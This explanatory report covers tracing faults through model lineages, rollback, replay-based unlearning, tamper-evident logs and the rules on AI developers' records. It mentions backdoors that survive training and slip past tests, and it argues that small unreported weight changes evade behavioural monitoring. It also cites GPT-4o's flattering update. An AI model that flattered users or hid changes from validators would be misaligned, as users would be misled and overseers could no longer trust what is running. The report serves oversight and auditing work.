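A developer with a test that detects the fault can use the same halving search that finds the first disagreement between two training records. S4 fails, S2 passes and S3 fails, so U3 introduced the fault. In *MGit*, Hao, Mendoza and colleagues (2023) built this kind of search into a version-control system for models. The search found the failing model up to 1.5 times faster than other searches, and they expect a greater advantage in longer lineages.

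The search can identify the wrong update if the fault doesn't appear in every test. If S4 has the fault but passes its test by luck, engineers will move on to the later snapshots and might identify U6 as the cause. The developer would then return to S5, which also has the fault. So before concluding that an update caused the fault, engineers should test the snapshot before it several times and read the record of what the update changed.

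### Which of the twelve models are affected?

If U3 was a faulty update, the list starts with S3 and grows to eight of the twelve models: S3 to S8, B2 and D. It leaves out S0, S1 and S2, which the developer made before the fault, and B1, which branched off at S2. A search by date could wrongly include B1, because engineers may have trained it after U3. Each model on the list still needs its own test, because the fault may not have reached all of them.

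If nobody recorded that D learned from S6's text, the list has only seven models, and D stays in service with whatever it picked up. MGit can fill some gaps in lineage records by comparing a new model's layers and weights with those of the models it already tracks and choosing the most similar one as the parent. In a test on 23 language models from Hugging Face, it placed 22 correctly. But it wouldn't connect D to S6 if D started from unrelated weights. To find D, the developer could search its dataset records for text that S6 wrote, and its usage records for customers who collected S6's answers in bulk.

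A false record needs a different search, because the weights may be sound and the problem may be in decisions that relied on the record. For example, the typing error changed S3's safety score from 71 to 61, so S4 passed with 60 when it should have needed 69. S3 needs only a corrected entry, but S4's approval is no longer valid. S5's reviewers compared it with S4, which should have failed, so they must review S5 again.

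Retro's shortcut would have let the review stop at S4 if S4 had scored 70, because its approval would have been right either way. The shortcut rarely helps with weights, though. U4 started from all the weights in S3, so almost any repair to S3 changes U4's input.

In this example, S4 really was much worse than S3, so the review has uncovered a second problem. The developer should now start a new search from U4.

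If the entry for U3 was correct when written and a disk error damaged it later, all twelve models can stay in service. The developer looks for a copy that matches the logged hash and replaces the damaged entry with it.

For the typing error, the correction could look like this:

```
type        correction
concerns    entry for U3, with its hash
recorded    safety score 61
correct     safety score 71
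evidence    original test output, with hash
reopens     approvals of S4 and S5
found by    internal audit, 3 September
```

Changing the old entry would break the log's hashes and hide what the committee believed when it approved S4. If the developer adds a separate correction instead, an investigator can see both scores and when the developer learned of the mistake. The log software should display the correction whenever someone opens the old entry, or readers will keep copying the wrong score.

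### Choosing a repair

When the weights themselves are faulty, the developer has four main choices:

| Repair | Cost in the example | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to S2 | Little computing, but loses the improvements in U4 to U8 | U3 never influenced these weights |
| Replay from S2 without the fault | Five or six updates, plus new tests and approvals | The weights that the recorded training gives without the fault |
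| Train the fault away | One more update, plus tests | The chosen tests no longer find the fault |
| Withdraw the model | No computing, but users lose the model | The developer's own copies do no further harm |

A developer can combine these repairs. If the model learned an outdated mortgage rule from U3, the developer could return to S2 the same day, withdraw B2, warn the company that runs D, and start a replay in the background. If the rule affects few answers, training it away may be enough. A planted backdoor needs a stronger remedy, because later training can leave it in place and ordinary tests can miss it.

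### Rolling back

A developer that still has the previous version of a model can roll back quickly, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI said the full rollback took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback also removed changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data.

Rolling back discards more updates when people notice a fault late. After U8, the developer would have to discard five later updates to remove U3. B2 has no sound earlier version because its training began from S5. Its users would have to switch to another model, such as B1, until engineers repeat the fine-tuning from a sound parent.

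The stored copy also has to be exact. MGit can shrink a collection of related models by a factor of up to seven, but its strongest compression changes the weights slightly. It accepts the change if the model's accuracy stays within a set limit. A copy of S2 restored this way might work as well as the original but fail its hash check.

Old snapshots can also help an attacker. S3's file still has a valid signature after the developer withdraws it, so someone who controls the storage could put it back into service. Some systems prevent this with a hardware counter that can only go up. They sign each new state together with the counter's value and reject anything signed with an older value. This also blocks a legitimate return to S2.

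*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) solved this by treating a rollback as a new event. Its system, Rebound, checks each request against a policy, restores the old version as the current state, and records who asked for it and why in a tamper-evident log. An administrator can also bar particular versions from being restored, which would suit S3 to S8. The list of barred versions needs the same protection as the versions themselves, because otherwise an attacker could present an old list that still allowed S3.

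In tests on a system for releasing software, Rebound added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5 percent to the time of complex ones. A large model would take longer, because just hashing a two-terabyte snapshot takes many minutes.

### Replaying the history without the fault

A developer that wants to keep the benefits of U4 to U8 can start from S2, leave out the bad part of U3, and repeat everything that followed. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested this as a way to remove particular training examples. The training software logged the random seed, learning rate and examples for each small batch. During the replay, it replaced each unwanted example with a zero-weight blank, so the others kept their recorded positions.

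For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the replay removed a random 5 percent of the examples. Every weight and the optimizer's averages exactly matched those from a separate reference run. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have affected both. The log and list of examples took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one snapshot. But each run used a single GPU, and the method works only if the developer kept such a log during the original training.

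Even an exact replay requires a developer to choose between leaving blanks where the unwanted examples were and closing the gaps in the batches. On a smaller model, X also tried closing the gaps, and all four tests gave different weights from the version with blanks, though both had trained on the same remaining data. A developer that promises a "model without the bad data" should therefore state which version it means.

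The cost depends on where the bad data is. If $m$ unwanted examples are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the replay has to start just before the earliest of them. On average it covers a fraction of the run equal to about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

By this estimate, removing one example means replaying half the run, and removing 20 means replaying 95 percent. Removing 5 percent of the training data from the 2.8-billion-weight model took 3,136 seconds, barely less than the original run's 3,183. Removing a fault confined to U3 takes less computing. If U1 to U8 were equally long, replaying U4 to U8 would take 62.5 percent of the original computing, or 75 percent if the developer also repeated the sound part of U3. The developer would also have to repeat the training specific to B2 and D.

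Some updates can't simply be repeated. If U5 used reinforcement learning, the faulty model wrote some of U5's training data. Using the recorded text again could bring the fault back, while letting the corrected model write new text makes U5 a different update. Either way, nobody has tested or approved the new S8.

MGit, a system by Hao and colleagues, automates much of the rebuilding. It can store the program that makes each model from its parents. When an engineer supplies a corrected parent, MGit runs these programs to rebuild all descendants, each only after its parents are ready. A merge of B1 and B2 would therefore wait for the new B2. MGit never overwrites the old versions, so people can check the new ones before switching.

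In one experiment, Hao and colleagues trained a base model on deliberately altered text, then used MGit to rebuild the models descended from it. Most of the rebuilt models handled altered text better than the originals did, even though their own training data contained none. So an improvement to a parent can spread to its descendants automatically, although the models tested were far smaller than today's.

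### Why not just subtract U3?

The developer has S2 and S3, so it knows exactly how much U3 changed each weight and could subtract that change from S8 in minutes. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) proposes a similar method for removing people's data from image classifiers. The trainer stores the weight change from every batch that contains sensitive data and later subtracts the changes it wants to undo.

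Subtracting U3's change from later weights doesn't produce the model that training without U3 would have produced, because U4 to U8 all started from weights that contained that change. Suppose a model has a single weight, and each update moves it halfway towards the value that best fits that update's data. The weight is 0 in S2. The best fit for U3's bad data is 8, so the weight in S3 is 4. The best fit for U4's data is 10, so the weight in S4 is 7. Subtracting U3's change of 4 leaves 3, but without U3, U4 would have moved the weight from 0 to 5. The subtraction removes too much because U4 had already reduced the error from 4 to 2.

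By S8, the error has halved five times and is down to 0.125. Subtracting 4 now puts the weight 3.875 below its correct value, 31 times as far off as if the developer had done nothing.

For a real model, let $\delta$ be U3's faulty change and $P$ the combined effect of U4 to U8 on a small error. S8 then contains an error of roughly $P\delta$, and subtracting $\delta$ leaves

$$P\delta - \delta = (P - I)\,\delta$$

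This is close to zero only where later training barely changed the fault. Graves and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They found the method did little harm when it undid only a few batches, but the model needed some extra training after a larger removal.

*Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this error by writing out all of training and approximating it around the starting weights. In the simplest approximation, every example contributes a gradient calculated at those weights, which the developer can easily undo. The approximation mainly leaves out how later steps responded to earlier ones. The paper measures a repair by its distance from a model retrained without the bad data, which is 3.875 in the example above. Anyone who had the retrained model could just use it, so the paper derives an estimate of the distance that doesn't require it. It also finds that training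 a model so that its weights move less overall makes later removal more accurate.

An unlearning method that uses only S8 and the bad data cannot undo U3 exactly, because the right correction depends on what happened in U4 to U8. Stored snapshots can supply some of that information, and *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses a model's earlier states for unlearning.

### Keeping updates separate

The developer could instead plan for repairs before training begins. SISA, a method explained in *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy techniques, splits the training data into parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. If bad data turns up in one part, the developer retrains only that part's model. The repair is exact, but each model learns from only a fraction of the data, which is a serious drawback for language models. X describes newer designs that keep the data in separate adapters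 or prompts and leave the large shared model unchanged.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the rounding in a quantized model to keep updates separate. A 4-bit model can store only 16 values in each block of weights, so a range of original weights rounds to each value. The method trains a small correction to each weight that keeps it within its range, so rounding the corrected weights gives back the released file exactly. Liu, Lu and colleagues checked this on all 6.9 billion constrained weights of an 8-billion-weight model after each of six updates. The corrections are in a separate file, and removing it restores the original model.

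Subtraction is exact here because the released weights never change. If U3 to U8 were all corrections of this kind to S2, removing the whole correction would restore S2. It wouldn't produce what S8 would have been without U3, because the later corrections would have built on U3's.

Liu and colleagues also emphasize that each weight can move only a limited distance, which they can calculate before training, but this doesn't limit the harm to the same extent. In one failed run, every weight stayed within its range, but the model's perplexity was about two million, compared with about 11 to 29 for the released 4-bit model. So they don't claim that safety tests on the released model still apply after an update.

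When the room for corrections runs out, the developer has to round the weights to new values and release a new major version. In five such events, this lowered average benchmark scores by about 0.8 points. After a new major version, removing the correction file no longer undoes the earlier updates, so the developer should keep the previous release too.

### Training the fault away

Most methods for unlearning in language models start from the existing weights and train the model not to produce the unwanted material. Some reverse the usual training step to make the bad examples less likely, though this can destabilize the model. Continuing to train on clean data is simpler but may not be enough. Graves and colleagues found that attacks could still extract information from their image classifiers after a large amount of such training.

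Recent results give reason for caution about good test scores after unlearning. X cites two studies from 2025. Du and colleagues found that models could still leak substantial private information after unlearning, and Xu and colleagues found that apparently forgotten behaviour sometimes returned quickly. Yoon and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that "machine unlearning" should mean only removing the influence of specified data, not teaching a model to refuse or suppress an answer.

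Conversely, a repair can correct the weights but barely change the model's behaviour. After X's exact replay removed 400 of 4,000 examples from a Llama model, the model's scores on questions about those examples hardly changed. X lacked the comparison needed to explain this, but the original training may have taught the model little about them. Anyone repairing U3 should therefore report the effects on weights and behaviour separately.

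### What a rollback leaves behind

Suppose the bank's mortgage assistant, while running on S6, writes in its customer notes that one customer qualifies for a product the bank has withdrawn. After the bank returns to S2, the assistant reads the note and repeats the bad advice, even though U3 never affected S2's weights. OpenAI reported that users' saved memories had made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that they did so in general.

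Ding and colleagues note that an AI agent can leave behind access credentials, half-finished purchases and calendar reminders, as well as notes, after a conversation ends. They want each outside action to be traceable to the stored information that authorized it. The bank could then list every note and action from the period when S3 to S8 were in service, and decide which to cancel. Restoring the agent's whole memory from before U3 would be quicker, but would also erase the correct information customers had given it since.

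Search indexes can also cause problems. Many systems find documents by comparing lists of numbers that a model calculated from each text. If S6 calculated these numbers and S2 has to search them, the search may return the wrong documents, because the two models may represent the same sentence differently. The developer would need to rebuild the index with S2 or keep using the encoder that built it. In the system that Bochkov describes, each run uses a fixed set of memory files. If the record of S2 named such a set, engineers could restore the two together. They would still have to check that set for summaries written by a faulty model.

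Text written by a faulty model can also get into new training data. D was trained on S6's answers before anyone rolled S6 back, and the developer may have saved other answers for U9. Users' reactions to those answers are also suspect. If OpenAI trained a later model on the thumbs-up clicks from the weekend of the flattering GPT-4o, that model could learn to flatter users too. The lineage graph should therefore include each collection of a model's outputs as an item with its own links.

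Kim and colleagues faced a similar problem because Retro can't undo effects outside the computer. If a repair changes what a user would have seen on screen, Retro sends that user the differences. The bank could likewise put old mortgage questions to the repaired model and contact customers whose answers changed. It can do this only if it kept the questions, which may be personal data.

### Permanent logs and the duty to delete

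The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have companies erase their personal data. A log that nobody can alter unnoticed seems to conflict with this right. If U3's entry contains a customer's chat, deleting the text changes the entry, so it no longer matches its recorded hash.

Developers can avoid most of the conflict by keeping the chat in ordinary storage and putting only its hash in the log. They can then delete the chat, and the log's other hashes will still match. But a plain hash doesn't always conceal the data. Someone could recover a phone number by trying every possible one, just as an investigator can recover an overwritten safety score. A computer that tries ten million numbers a second would try a billion in under two minutes.

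The usual remedy is to join a long random value to each piece of data before hashing it, and to store that value outside the log. Once the developer deletes the value along with the data, nobody can test guesses against the hash. In X's system, the log keeps an identifier for each deleted example, which X warns could itself conflict with a deletion request if it reveals who the person was. X suggests using coded identifiers that only the holder of a secret key can link to a person.

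Hashes don't help with the other uses of the data. Once the developer deletes a chat used in U3, nobody can rerun the original U3 to check that it produced S3. Any replay would have a blank in the chat's place, which should give different weights. An auditor who wants to check the original history has to do so before the deletion and keep a signed result.

The weights may also retain some of what the chat contained. As Graves and colleagues point out, attackers can sometimes tell from a model whether a particular record was in its training data, so deleting the file may not protect the person. Whether the developer must also retrain or delete the affected snapshots is a legal question.

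A rollback can undo a deletion. Suppose a customer's chat was part of U1's data, and the developer later used U7 to remove its influence. Returning to S2 to escape the fault in U3 would restore that influence. Before restoring any snapshot, the developer should check it against every erasure request received since the snapshot was made. Rebound's list of barred versions could enforce this check, because Burke and colleagues designed it to cover data-retention limits as well as compromised software. The developer could then delete the barred snapshot and still have a log entry showing that it existed.

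## Who holds the record and what rules require

An intact log is of little use to the bank's customer if the developer can refuse to show it. Outsiders can use a record to hold a company to account only if they can demand it and the company has something to lose if it is false. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have recently given outsiders more power over AI developers' records, mostly the power to demand documents. The main rules don't require hash chains, outside witnesses or a stored copy of every version's weights.

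### Six months of logs, ten years of documents

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed record-keeping duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. The bank's assistant would probably not count as high-risk if it only answered questions about mortgages, but that would change if it also judged whether applicants could repay.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for a company that uses the system, such as the bank. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years. If no other law requires longer storage, the bank may have lawfully deleted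 the log of a March conversation by the time a customer complains in December about the advice it contained, though the provider must still have the technical documentation.

That paperwork includes some lineage information. The provider must describe any pre-trained systems it built on, where the training data came from and how it has since changed the system. It must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, though an ordinary signature is enough. Authorities can demand the documents and logs, and a company that gives them incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide turnover.

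Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires most providers to document how they trained and tested a model, keep the documents up to date, and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. A voluntary code of practice adds a documentation form that includes the models the provider fine-tuned to make this one and, where available, a hash of the model file. Companies that sign the code also promise to protect the information from "unintended alterations", a phrase that fits damage from a failing disk better than an engineer deliberately changing a 71 to a 91.

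The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

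Systems already on the market by then also get a grace period, which lasts until their design changes significantly. A developer that put a high-risk system based on S8 on the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules until a later update changed its design significantly. The evidence of when that happened would be the developer's own record of its updates, which it doesn't yet have to keep in the form the Act prescribes.

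### Approving changes in advance

If a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, it normally has to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. That would be unworkable for a system that learns every day. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes that the provider planned and described in the documentation for the first assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, for medical devices. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

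Suppose a plan lets the maker of an X-ray program retrain it on new images from the same type of scanner, provided the program still finds at least 90 percent of fractures. If U3 used images from another type of scanner, U3 needed a new application, and the versions built on it may need one too. A false dataset label in U3's lineage record would hide the change of scanner. Advance approval reduces paperwork, but it makes the lineage record the main evidence that S8 is still an approved device.

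Neither arrangement requires the company to keep snapshots. Part 11, an older FDA rule on electronic records, comes closer to requiring tamper-evidence than anything in the AI Act. Where it applies, companies must keep time-stamped audit trails, and changes to a record may not obscure the earlier information. But the FDA announced in 2003 that it would not always enforce the audit-trail requirement. The rule also doesn't require anyone outside the company to hold a copy.

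### Three state laws on frontier models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so a developer can't apply the definition without some record of lineage. Suppose S0 took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and each update added 3 × 10²⁴. S3 is under the threshold, at 9.9 × 10²⁵, and S4 is over it, at 1.02 × 10²⁶. If nobody recorded U3, the developer would count only 9.9 × 10²⁵ for S4 and wrongly conclude that it isn't a frontier model.

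Before a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. Large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They describe in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. This sensibly avoids a new report every five hours, but a developer could treat U3 as minor and publish nothing about it. The report doesn't have to name a parent model or contain a hash.

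The law requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the redacted information for five years. It also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. That exception would probably cover an engineer's honest typing error, but it might not cover publishing a safety score that someone had deliberately raised from 71 to 91. Employees who reasonably believe that their company has broken the law can report it to the state's attorney general without retaliation, and this may be the most likely way for a false record to be discovered.

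Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If they learn more later, amending the report is optional. Tampering with the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* has the same condition. If an intruder altered S3 and nobody was killed or injured, the developer might therefore have no duty under this part of either law to tell the state.

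Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have made developers keep detailed test results. The legislature replaced that version with a text much closer to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final law dropped outside audits, though the state's Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

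Illinois kept the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but can set security and confidentiality rules. Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and name any material departures from the law. A good auditor could use this access to request U3's log entry and test output. If the developer never recorded them, the auditor could criticise the omission but couldn't recover the missing information.

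DLA Piper (2026) calls the Illinois law the only AI law in the country that requires a third-party audit. The public gets only a high-level summary and redacted material. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any Illinois agency an explicit right to the report.

### Banks

Banks have had rules about models for much longer. Nagaraj designed his logging scheme around model risk management, under which a bank validates a model before use and then monitors it. In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends an inventory of models, adequate documentation and attention to how models depend on each other. It also advises banks to validate models they buy, while recognising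 that the vendor may withhold the code and data.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it doesn't cover the bank's mortgage assistant. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), KPMG expects the agencies to ask for public comment on AI models, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

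| Rule | Tamper-evidence | Snapshots | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | no | no | in the documentation |
| EU, general-purpose models | no, but the voluntary code covers accidental changes | no | parent models, under the voluntary code |
| FDA change control plans | only through the older audit-trail rule | no | changes must fit the plan |
| California and New York | no | no | indirectly, through the count of operations |
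| Illinois | no, but an auditor assesses internal controls | no | only what the auditor asks for |
| US bank guidance | no | no | an inventory, excluding generative AI |

### What developers disclose and outsiders can see

Some developers keep more than the law requires. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of later models it uses extensively inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it much more likely that an investigator in 2029 could still run S8. The promise doesn't cover snapshots from the middle of a training run or the logs needed to replay one. It is also unclear whether "every model" includes every update released under the same name.

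Open research projects have disclosed the most. In 2023 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published 154 snapshots of each of its Pythia models, along with the training data in its original order. Anyone can use these to check parts of the training, as they can with Gensyn's OPEN-1B. Companies with a commercial product to protect are unlikely to publish as much, so their records will reach outsiders mainly through auditors and evaluators.

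An audit can cover a company's policies without checking whether its records are accurate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* has auditors confirm that a company's policies on model assurance exist and are under version control, and check for policies on audit logging in cloud training systems. A company could pass these checks even if its entry for U3 were false. To find the error, an auditor would have to choose a few updates, open their entries and compare them with the original data and test output.

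Evaluators have sometimes had much closer access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face attack at its offices, though OpenAI decided which period they could investigate. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, proposes a matrix that matches kinds of access to the risks they create. This could help evaluators and developers agree on what an investigation needs before something goes wrong. RUSI stresses that its list of risks and controls isn't exhaustive.

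Evaluators also have to show that they can protect what they see. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an outside auditor examines the security controls for METR's testing platform. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date, here 1 August 2025, but not whether they worked over the following months.

### Changes too small for a test to notice

Nagaraj points out that if the law requires a developer to stop using a model until a validator has approved each significant change, the developer has a reason to make changes without reporting them. A validator who can't see the weights might try to detect unreported changes by regularly asking the model the same questions and measuring how much its answers have changed. Nagaraj proves that this method can never detect every possible change.

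Let $W$ be the approved weights, $\Delta$ an unreported change to them, and $D(\Delta)$ the resulting difference in the answers. The validator can detect only differences larger than some $\delta$, because small ones are indistinguishable from noise. If $\Delta$ is zero, so is $D$. A model's answer probabilities also vary smoothly with its weights, so a tiny change in the weights produces a tiny change in the answers. For any $\delta$ above zero, there must therefore be some distance $r$ above zero such that

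$$\|\Delta\| < r \quad \Rightarrow \quad D(\Delta) < \delta$$

Every change smaller than $r$ goes unnoticed, whichever weights it affects. A more precise test makes $\delta$ smaller, but $r$ is nonzero whenever $\delta$ is.

The proof doesn't give the size of $r$ for any real model, how quickly it shrinks as tests improve, or how it depends on the amount of data the validator receives. In an experiment on Nagaraj's 24-weight classifier, with a detection threshold of 0.001, the test missed all 20 changes of size 0.01 and caught all 20 of size 0.05. The difference in the answers grew roughly with the square of the change, which would put the limit for changes like these at about 0.03, but nobody can scale that number up to a model with a trillion weights.

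The theorem also doesn't show that the unnoticed changes are dangerous. A change that barely affects the answers to the test questions may barely affect any others. A more familiar problem is that a fault such as a backdoor shows up only on questions that weren't in the test. That problem may well matter more in practice, and it can occur with changes much larger than $r$.

Nagaraj concludes that validators need to inspect the weights directly at regular intervals as well as monitor continuously, though he calls this a recommendation rather than a theorem. He suggests setting the interval by dividing the total hidden change the validator can tolerate by the fastest rate at which it could build up, which the validator has to estimate or assume. If the tolerance is 0.03 and hidden changes could add up to 0.01 a month, the validator should inspect the weights at least every three months.

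His suggested tolerance, the largest change that the test can miss, doesn't work as it stands. In his own classifier it is infinite, because adding the same amount, however large, to every class's score changes none of the answers. Such changes are harmless, but because of them the validator has to choose a tolerance in some other way, preferably based on behaviour.

Direct inspection avoids the blind spot because an inspector can compare the hash of the weights with the one logged for S8. The inspector still has to confirm that the hashed weights are the ones used to serve customers, so Nagaraj wants secure hardware to attest which weights are running. If the hashes don't match, the inspector would then have to test the model's behaviour to find out whether the change matters.

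Nagaraj would also require more evidence for bigger changes. For a small weight adjustment, the developer would send a hash and measures of drift. For a new training objective, the developer would give a validator all the training data in a protected environment, and a person would have to approve the model after an inspection. This proposal is more demanding than any rule in the table, but it would fit easily into the kind of change plan the FDA already approves.

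### Should an outsider hold the copies?

Since a witness sees only hashes, a law could require developers to send log heads to one without exposing anyone's trade secrets.

The entries themselves are more sensitive, because test reports may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, and some records contain customers' conversations. A developer can encrypt an entry before giving it to the custodian, but if only the developer has the key, it can withhold the key from an investigator. If the custodian also has the key, a thief could steal it from either of them.

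A better arrangement is to split the key between the developer, the custodian and a regulator so that any two of them can rebuild it. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of having its share stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least two shares is

$$3 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.98 + 0.02^3 \approx 0.0012$$

or about 0.12 percent. The same calculation gives the risk of losing the key if each party has a 2 percent chance of losing its share. The developer could no longer block access alone, and neither could the custodian read the entries alone. Privacy takes a little more work. If each customer's data has a separate key, the parties can meet a request for erasure by destroying their shares of that key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including the custodian's.

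The case is weaker for snapshots, because a second set is affordable to store but much harder to protect. Someone who steals S8 can run it without the developer's monitoring or usage limits, and nobody can recall the stolen copy. In an earlier report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of security for weights. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns the third level, meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, into 262 controls that a developer could introduce over six to 12 months. A custodian would have to match that protection, or thieves would target it instead of the developer.

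RAND adapted these controls from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST. The catalogue's measures for protecting audit logs include write-once storage, cryptographic protection and keeping the log on a separate system. Such a log can show who opened or copied the S3 file, but it isn't meant to show whether U3 used version 2 or version 3 of the dataset. A developer with excellent security could therefore still have a poor lineage record.

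For most snapshots, it would be safer to leave the weights with the developer, deposit their hashes outside the company and require the developer to keep the files for a fixed period. Inspectors could then run S3 on the developer's own machines, under security rules like those Illinois allows for its auditors. If S3 went missing, the regulator could penalise the developer for failing to keep it. The rule would also have to guarantee that inspectors can run the model, which METR couldn't do with the research model from the Hugging Face attack.
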